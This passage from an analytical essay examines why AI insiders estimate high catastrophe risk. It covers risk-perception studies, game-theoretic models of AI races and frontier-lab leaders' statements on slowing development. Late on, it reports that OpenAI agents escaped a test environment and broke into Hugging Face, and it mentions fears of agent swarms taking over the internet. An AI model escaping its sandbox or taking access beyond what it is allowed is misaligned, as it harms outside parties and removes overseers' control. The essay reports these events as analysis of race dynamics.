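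Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men might see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from" so much of the world, while women and nonwhite men might see more because they have less power and are more vulnerable. Flynn and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not fully test this power explanation, and they found little support for the part they could test. The standardised regression coefficient for being a white man, which measures on a common scale how strongly this predicted perceived risk, was 0.33 in size when used alone. It was still 0.31 after the researchers held constant perceived control over health risks, income, education, political orientation and several other variables. But a question about control over one's own health is a poor measure of power over nuclear plants or chemical companies.

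The researchers also compared the 246 white men with the lowest ratings to everyone else. Among these men, 73.6% disagreed that they had very little control over risks to their health, against 63.1% of the others. The gap in trust was about twice as large. Of these men, 62.6% trusted the experts and engineers who build, operate and regulate nuclear plants, against 39.7% of the others. A person with no control over a reactor may still feel safe because she trusts the people who control it.

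Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, tested the power explanation more closely with a national sample of 1,192 people. Their vulnerability index combined six questions, including whether respondents felt discriminated against, had benefited from economic growth and had very little control over risks to their health. People who scored as more vulnerable gave higher risk ratings, but vulnerability and beliefs about environmental injustice did not fully explain the differences by race and gender. Because the index combines control with poor health and economic insecurity, it cannot show how much of the link between vulnerability and risk ratings is due to control.

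A rival explanation is that people judge dangers in ways that protect the standing of their cultural group. Kahan, Braman and colleagues called this identity-protective cognition in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). On this view, a man who owes his status to industry has a motive to dismiss claims that industry is dangerous, however much he controls it.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005) surveyed 1,844 Americans about nuclear power, global warming and pollution for *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, an earlier version of the work. They measured whether respondents favoured hierarchy or equality, and individualism or solidarity. White men who favoured hierarchy and individualism had an average concern score of 2.61, compared with 3.23 for white men who favoured equality and solidarity. Black men who favoured equality and solidarity averaged 3.38, which was not significantly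 different from the score of white men with the same outlook. Once the researchers controlled for these worldviews, being Black no longer predicted concern. The difference between men and women also nearly disappeared when the researchers separated out white men who favoured hierarchy.

These results weaken the power explanation but don't eliminate it. White men with different worldviews differed more than it would predict. However, Black men who favoured hierarchy and individualism scored 3.21, far above white men with the same outlook, as the power explanation would also predict. Only 8% of the 153 Black men in the survey had that outlook, so this comparison depends on about a dozen people.

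If identity protection were the main influence on insiders, most would probably play down the dangers of AI, because their status depends on building it. High estimates of those dangers would then need another explanation, such as a professional culture that respects people for taking them seriously.

### Experts who could not govern the hazard

The public may reason about control differently from specialists, so the closest comparison is with experts who understood a shared danger but could not control what others did about it. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, are one example. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, warned the US government that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would set off an arms race and damage the prospects for international control. In July, 70 project scientists signed a petition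 by Leo Szilard urging restraint. Neither document changed the government's decision to use the bombs on Japan.

The same community had also considered a danger that it could investigate by calculation. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists including Hans Bethe calculated that it would not. The scientists were therefore reassured about a danger that depended on physics, but some remained alarmed about one that depended on how governments acted. Their position resembles that of an insider who is confident about her own models but not about the race. This does not show that a lack of control caused the alarm, because the scientists had good reasons for both judgments.

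The scientists who knew about the bomb and had limited authority did not all reach the same view. Also in June 1945, a scientific panel consisting of Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer told the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The panel also said it had no special competence in the political questions. Franck and Szilard's supporters gave arguments rather than numerical estimates, and those who signed were the scientists most willing to object.

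For *World's top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target* (2024), Damian Carrington of the *Guardian* contacted 843 lead authors and review editors who had worked on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Of the 380 who replied, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures, and only 6% thought the world would keep to the international target of 1.5°C. Almost three-quarters blamed a lack of political will, and 60% blamed corporate interests. These experts thought that people could limit warming, and were pessimistic largely because they expected governments and companies not to do enough.

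The survey did not establish whether the scientists who felt most powerless gave the highest forecasts. Unlike climate scientists, who mostly study the hazard, AI insiders help to create it and often own shares in the companies that do. Emissions also come from billions of people, while there are only a few frontier labs. Climate scientists have physical models that connect a given amount of emissions to a range of temperatures. No comparable model connects the pace of AI development to the chance of extinction, so an insider's feelings have more room to affect the estimate.

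### Whether people can act and whether they will

A risk estimate depends on what people *will* do, but most questions about control concern what they *can* do. The hypothetical engineer gives catastrophe a 20% chance if the AI race continues and 4% if all the companies slow down. If she thinks they can't slow down together, her estimate is 20%. If she thinks they can but sees only a 25% chance that they will, it is 16%. If she raises that chance to 90%, her estimate falls to 5.6%. In both of the last two cases she believes the companies can slow down together, but the first estimate is almost three times the second.

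This may be one reason why ratings of controllability predict so little about shared dangers. Untreated sewage seemed both controllable and risky because people could stop dumping it but had not. Trust might matter more than control for the same reason, since someone who trusts the authorities expects them to use their power.

Premise 2, that feeling in control makes a shared danger seem smaller, therefore does not hold as a general rule. A narrower version still holds, in which people judge a shared danger to be greater when they expect that those who could prevent it will not act. For insiders, that expectation depends on what they think their competitors will do.

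## Individual and collective control in a race

One competitor in a race has less control over the outcome than the whole group does. How much less depends on how much it gives up by being careful, which competitors could cause a catastrophe, and how its rivals respond.

### A worked example

Individual and collective control can both be expressed as reductions in the total risk of catastrophe:

individual control = risk if everyone is careless − risk if one developer alone is careful

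collective control = risk if everyone is careless − risk if everyone is careful

Suppose four developers each have a 25% chance of being the first to build a dangerous AI system. The probability of catastrophe is 20% if the first developer was careless and 5% if it was careful. These numbers are illustrative. If all four are careless, the total risk is 20%.

Care takes time, so a developer that becomes careful on its own falls behind. If its chance of finishing first drops from 25% to 5%, the total risk is

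0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.25%.

Its individual control is therefore 0.75 percentage points. If all four become careful, none loses ground to the others and the risk falls to 5%. Their collective control is 15 points, 20 times as much.

In this example, individual control equals the careful developer's chance of finishing first multiplied by 15 points. It is larger when being careful slows the developer down less, or when the developer is far enough ahead to be careful without losing its lead.

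| Situation | Chance of finishing first when careful | Total risk | Individual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care puts the developer out of the race | 0% | 20% | 0 points |
| Care costs a lot of speed | 5% | 19.25% | 0.75 points |
| Care costs some speed | 15% | 17.75% | 2.25 points |
| Care costs no speed | 25% | 16.25% | 3.75 points |
| The developer has a long lead | 80% | 8% | 12 points |

Even when taking precautions has no downside for a developer, one of four equal developers has only a quarter of the group's control. Less burdensome safety methods would still help, partly because careless rivals would have less reason to refuse them.

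A developer's control also depends on how many of the others are already careful. Suppose care always reduces a developer's odds against a careless rival by the same proportion. The first developer to become careful then lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points, the second by 1.3, the third by 2.8 and the last by 10.2. The last careless developer matters most because it has a 68% chance of beating its three careful rivals. Engineers therefore have good reason to feel powerless if their company would have to slow down first, but not if it is the last one still racing.

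### Why competitors cut back on safety

The example takes each developer's carelessness as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled why developers might choose it. Their model works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
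3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions cost speed.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

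Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

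*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1.

With four teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, every team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team switched to complete safety, it would win only about 8% of the time and the risk would fall to about 46%. If all four switched, the risk would be zero. Individual control is therefore about 4 percentage points, and collective control is 50. Switching alone would also lower a team's chance of building a successful AI from 12.5% to about 8%, whereas each team would have a 25% chance if all four switched.

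Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

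Less enmity between teams makes the race safer because a team that would be content with a rival's success has less to gain from winning. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. However, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing about them. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, which is little when the race is close.

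Competition might even push companies towards an outcome they expect to regret. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work as well as people. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

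### How much of the danger comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster three labs would go in a race than under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a constant share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it builds each more capable model.

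A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them stand to gain. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and getting through the takeoff period a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, take 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then calculated what would happen if all three labs followed a common rule that set the same research share for each and maximised their joint payoff. They would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. They would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to a halt. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe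 would be 47%.

Labs go faster in the race than under the rule for two reasons. First, they are in a contest, where a lab gains by taking the prize from its rivals. Second, each lab's speed endangers all three, but it counts only its own losses. These causes reinforce each other, so the share of the risk gap that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which cause the calculation removes first.

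| Probability of catastrophe in the race | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The average is the fairest single figure, and it means that ending the competition for market leadership would leave part of the problem, because labs with nothing to win from each other would still endanger each other.

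If one lab alone adopted the 0.06% share, its rivals would cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Individual control, as defined above, assumes that the rivals don't change their behavior. If their shares stay at 50%, Gan's formula gives a probability of about 61%, so one lab has about 14 percentage points of individual control and the three together have 69 points of collective control.

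In Gan's model, one lab has a fifth of the group's control, compared with a twentieth for one developer in the four-developer example. The models differ in which labs can cause a catastrophe. In Gan's, every lab's systems are dangerous whether or not the lab is ahead, so a lab that nearly stops removes most of its own third of the hazard. In the example, only the first system matters, and a developer that holds back mostly lets a careless one finish first. An insider who thinks any lab could cause the catastrophe should therefore feel less helpless than one who thinks only the winner could.

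If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, because the labs would respond by racing harder. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower it to 4%. Gan also concluded that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals.

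These results illustrate a mechanism. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose the assumed racing speed, so the model cannot show that real labs race because of such a contest. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, labs in the model would race that fast even without a contest, because they are impatient and ignore the danger to their rivals. The model also leaves out the revenue labs earn along the way and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

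### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Competitors can be stuck in a race for different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other will, and races only because it fears the other won't. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts the others will help goes after a rabbit instead.

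The same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a simple model with two sides. If neither builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it first and keeps control, that side gains *W* and the other loses *W*. With probability *q*, the first side to build it loses control, and both sides lose *D*. If both race, each is equally likely to build it first.

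Suppose that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so *W* = 1 and *D* = 9. One side's expected payoffs are then:

| What happens | Catastrophe risk of 5% | Catastrophe risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, racing is better against a rival that pauses (0.50 against 0) and against one that races (−0.45 against −1.40), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, racing against a rival that has paused is worse than pausing too, and the game is a stag hunt. The switch occurs at

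*q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*),

which is 10% here.

In a stag hunt, a side should pause if it has enough trust that its rival will pause too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call the level of trust it needs the minimum trust threshold. In the example, a side facing a 20% risk should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. At a 50% risk, the threshold falls to 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the risk is 5%, even certainty that the rival will pause would not be enough. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, so the stag hunt is the easier problem.

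An engineer in a prisoner's dilemma knows that her company would keep racing even if all its rivals stopped. Stopping the race would require changing the companies' incentives, for example by penalising those that race. In a stag hunt, her company would stop if it could be sure that the others would too, so reliable inspections might be enough. She might also have more control than she feels she has, if the other companies are waiting for the same assurance. Geoffrey Irving describes a stag hunt when he remarks that the heads of the labs want to take only steps that others also take.

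In the model, a higher catastrophe estimate makes a joint pause easier to reach, so insiders with high estimates should see more scope for collective control, which is a problem for the low-control explanation. They could still feel helpless if they think their rivals are less worried. Suppose one side believes the risk is 20% and the other believes it is 5%. The less worried side races whatever the other does. The more worried side then does better by racing (−1.80) than by pausing (−2.60), even though it expects the race to go very badly.

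How people value winning is also disputed. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because nobody can retaliate once a rival has switched on an AI that it controls. The essay replies that the threshold is 50% only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. Most people would consider extinction much worse. But a reader objected that leaders who hope advanced AI will save them from ageing may put enormous value on getting it soon, which would raise the threshold.

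*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. It starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing also make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about their own survival. If so, a state that races invites a pre-emptive attack and may lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overturn the state's political order. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if it expected others to.

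The argument is persuasive only about states that accept both its assumptions and the danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and a government that thinks it very unlikely might still consider racing worthwhile. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise another objection to the prisoner's dilemma, that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung later judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the United States could start the race it fears by acting on a mistaken belief that China is already racing.

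### Pacing between rivals that watch each other

Real competitors revise their choices as a race unfolds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a catastrophe that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

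The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race onwards from the threshold:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. Racing together also earns them more than pacing together, so they are not trapped, whatever the danger to everyone else.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down.
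- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leading firm slows to the pace of safety progress until its rival catches up. If the rival then does the same, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival always races, the leader gets only a short period of safety, loses its lead, and earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Slowing down can therefore achieve a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how the rival behaves. Individual control, which holds rivals' behaviour fixed, leaves out the influence a firm has when its rivals are ready to follow.

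Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that hides its progress until it releases a product can race undetected and build a lead before its rival reacts. For much of the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay before the rival reacts is short enough. Giving outside evaluators access to a company's internal work, as Amodei has promised to do at Anthropic, would shorten that delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, but competitors can use information differently in the two models. In Armstrong's, teams choose their precautions once, and a team that learns a rival is close behind can only cut its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm can speed up when it sees its rival do so, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Transparency is likely to help companies that are trying to keep an agreement,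 and may harm those that have none.

### An experimental race

People racing for money also watched their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round they chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

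The round payoffs follow an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which companies share a market in proportion to their speed and careful ones pay an extra cost. If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, several times what a player could expect to earn from the rounds. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

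The researchers had predicted that a 90% maximum would make people more careful than a 60% maximum, but it made almost no difference (a standardised effect of −0.03). Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The regressions suggest that this group chose Unsafe more often, as one would expect, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

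Rivals' behaviour was a better predictor. In an exploratory analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just done so. The type of model the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gave a weaker association that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. In the simplest analysis of race position, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In a more complex analysis, each extra step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after both players had chosen Safe. That result was barely significant, and lost significance when the researchers left out first-round choices.

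The experiment also differs from an AI race in ways that matter for control. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risks, so the players had no shared catastrophe to prevent. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned more per round than two who both chose Safe, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Every player had a rival, so the experiment did not test how people would behave without one.

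Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. When this tendency was strong, players who always chose Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the most successful players began with Unsafe and then copied their rival's last move. At 90%, they began with Safe and then copied their rival, so two such players would both choose Safe for the whole race.

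## What lab leaders say they can and cannot control

Leaders of frontier labs often say that nobody could stop AI development and that their own company could not safely slow down alone. Most also claim some control, saying that companies in democratic countries could slow down together and that developers could learn to make AI safe given enough time. Premise 3 of the low-control explanation, that race pressure leaves insiders perceiving little control, therefore fits only part of what leaders say, and it fits their statements about China best.

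### Early doubts that anyone could stop AI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation, and the two men helped found OpenAI that December. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

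Altman doubted that anyone could control whether AI would exist, but he thought a small group could influence who built it first. These beliefs gave him a reason to join the race. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra competitor usually makes disaster more likely. People who join because they cannot stop the race may therefore make it harder for the other competitors to stop.

OpenAI's founders disagreed about how much power one person would have inside a company building AGI. In September 2017, during negotiations over OpenAI's structure, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman. They disagreed with Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because a company on track to build AGI would be "much more important than any individual". They feared that Musk would end up with absolute control over the AGI, and reminded him that OpenAI's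 goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship".

Musk had the same fear about Google DeepMind, then OpenAI's main rival. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote in a 2016 email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. These founders worried about who would have control as well as about having little themselves, like the survey respondents who feared nuclear plants because they distrusted the people running them.

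Musk has since moved between trying to restrain AI and building it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause. Three months later he said he hadn't expected anyone to agree to it (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. According to a secondary report, Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk*, he did so because he could be "a spectator or a participant", and only a participant could influence the direction of AI. Like Altman in 2015, Musk saw little chance of stopping the race but some chance of shaping its result.

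Musk's forecasts do not fit the low-control explanation well, because he seems to expect very little human control in the long run without concluding that disaster is likely. In July 2025 he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, and would at least like to be alive to see it happen (Hetzner's *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (2025)). A year later he told an interviewer that he expected humans to lose control within ten years, but also predicted an "age of amazing abundance" (The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026)).

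### Rival companies and rival states

Amodei believes governments can restrain commercial rivals but not China. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said Western companies can all "be brought under the same law", so each knows the others are taking the same precautions. He described relations between the United States and China as "Hobbesian international anarchy", meaning that no higher authority could enforce an agreement between them. He expected both countries to build AI as fast as they could by default, but he thought treaties might make things 10% safer and considered that improvement worth having.

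Amodei's answer was to widen the American lead over China. If American companies were two years ahead, he argued, they could spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead. If the two countries were level, a delay for safety would let China move in front. Restricting China's access to advanced chips would lengthen the lead without requiring American companies to go faster, although he admitted that the effort might be futile. He also thought that very strong evidence of a danger to civilisation might persuade both governments to hold back, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing it should be their first task.

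In another interview, in August 2025, Amodei said that a pause was not possible. He again mentioned geopolitical adversaries, but he also complained that trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him when he proposed even slight restraint. This second obstacle does not depend on China, because investors would still want their returns if every Chinese lab closed.

Amodei returned to the difference between companies and states in January 2026, when he appeared with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis expected it to take five to ten. Amodei said he would prefer the longer timeline. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, he replied that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable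 agreement with them would be very hard to reach. But if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out, according to the forum's transcript.

Amodei called rivalry between companies solvable and rivalry with China the obstacle. However, his solution depended on chip controls, which only the US government could impose. When asked about the government's policy, he said that Anthropic was "just one company" trying to operate in the environment that exists.

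Hassabis agreed that a slightly slower pace might be good, but said it would require coordination. He called the technical problem of making AI safe "very tractable" if researchers had enough time and could work together. If separate projects raced each other, he said, ensuring safety would be much harder. He thought developers could achieve technical control under the right conditions, but that race pressure could prevent them from doing so.

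Amodei gave his fullest denial of control the same month, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". His argument had several steps:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
2. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going.
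3. AI has so much economic and military value, and an agreement would be so hard to enforce, that he saw no way to persuade those countries to stop.
4. Denying them chips for a few years could give the democracies a buffer, which they could spend on building AI more carefully.
5. A common legal framework could then manage the race between companies within the democracies.

Even the fourth and fifth steps were in difficulty. American policymakers had largely rejected export controls and regulation that Amodei considered common sense, and he blamed the enormous sums to be made from AI. He called this "the trap", meaning that AI is such a glittering prize that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain it at all. This view is more pessimistic about collective control than his remark about Hassabis suggests, because companies might be able to work out their rivalry under a law that bound them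 all, but such a law might never pass.

In the same essay, though, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He thought research on understanding and steering AI models had a good chance of succeeding in time to matter. He was thus more confident in technical control than in anyone's ability to slow the race.

His company, Anthropic, has sometimes claimed more control over the rivalry with China. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, it argued that democracies already held a substantial lead in computing power and that their task was "largely to avoid squandering" it. On this view, the United States and its allies can determine how close the race is by choosing what they sell, though an individual company can only ask them to do so.

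### The turn towards pacing in 2026

During 2026 several leaders who had described a slowdown as impractical began to call for one. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A few days later Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models and said he was "optimistic about finding solutions" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)).

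Altman changed his tone after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". On 29 July he told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. OpenAI had also helped word a staff petition which stated that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone, so the petition partly reflects management's view of the race.

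In September Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He had become convinced of this because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

Amodei also gave a reason unrelated to rivals for not wanting a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone effectively, so slowing down to study their risks would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and he believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. A leader may therefore refuse to slow down because he thinks the extra time would be of little use, not because he feels trapped in a race.

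Between January and September, Amodei became both more alarmed and more hopeful about collective action. Under the low-control explanation, one would expect alarm and hope to move in opposite directions, although the new evidence about AI could have raised his alarm whatever he thought about control. Alarm may also have made him look harder for ways to act, as concern about climate change seemed to strengthen people's sense of efficacy in Milfont's surveys. His view of China did not change. He wrote that the democracies can slow down only as much as the lead of American companies allows, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they delay longer.

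### The endorsements of 12 September

Three other leaders endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September 2026. About an hour after it appeared, Musk quoted it and added "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the essay's direction correct, though he thought its details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz found his support surprising because he thought Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

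The endorsements are good evidence that these leaders wanted others to think a joint slowdown was possible, but much weaker evidence of what each would give up for it. None of the three messages included a limit on speed, and Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Berkowitz wondered whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant.

Connor Martin is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who previously worked on national security at the US Treasury. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he detected a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. People who believe this see an indefinite pause as impractical but may still hope to slow development somewhat.

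Martin compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without an assurance that the other will not take advantage. His description fits a stag hunt better, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would keep racing even if it were sure the other would slow down. If Amodei and Altman would slow down once they had a reliable assurance, they have more collective control than the comparison implies, and their public agreement makes that control a little easier to use. If they would cheat anyway, the agreement means little. Their statements alone are not enough to determine which game they are in.

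### Leaders who think companies can act alone

Other technology leaders disagreed about whether companies needed to coordinate. Huamani (2026) collected their positions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* four days after Amodei's essay.

| Leader | View of a coordinated slowdown | Preferred means of control |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Supports it | National safety requirements, and cooperation between labs with or without government support |
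| Musk (SpaceX) | Supports it | Rivals test each other's new models |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Supports it | A standards body, probably funded by the industry, that tests models |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | Broad representation of countries and fields, not a handful of companies |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Opposes it | Each lab sets a safe pace for itself |
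| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Opposes it | Market forces, with no new laws |

Musk's proposal is unusual because it uses competition between labs as a means of control. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe to release. He argued that competitors could find problems within a week or two and have an incentive to "keep the others honest". In July he had suggested that the leading companies begin with a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, according to Fortune (2026). The same incentive could also lead competitors to exaggerate problems to delay a rival's product.

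Zuckerberg claimed most plainly that individual labs have control. He wrote that each lab is itself responsible for safety, has an incentive to take as long as safe training requires, and has "the ability to take its own actions" to do so. He also thought companies already had good reason to be careful, because they would face significant liability if their models caused harm.

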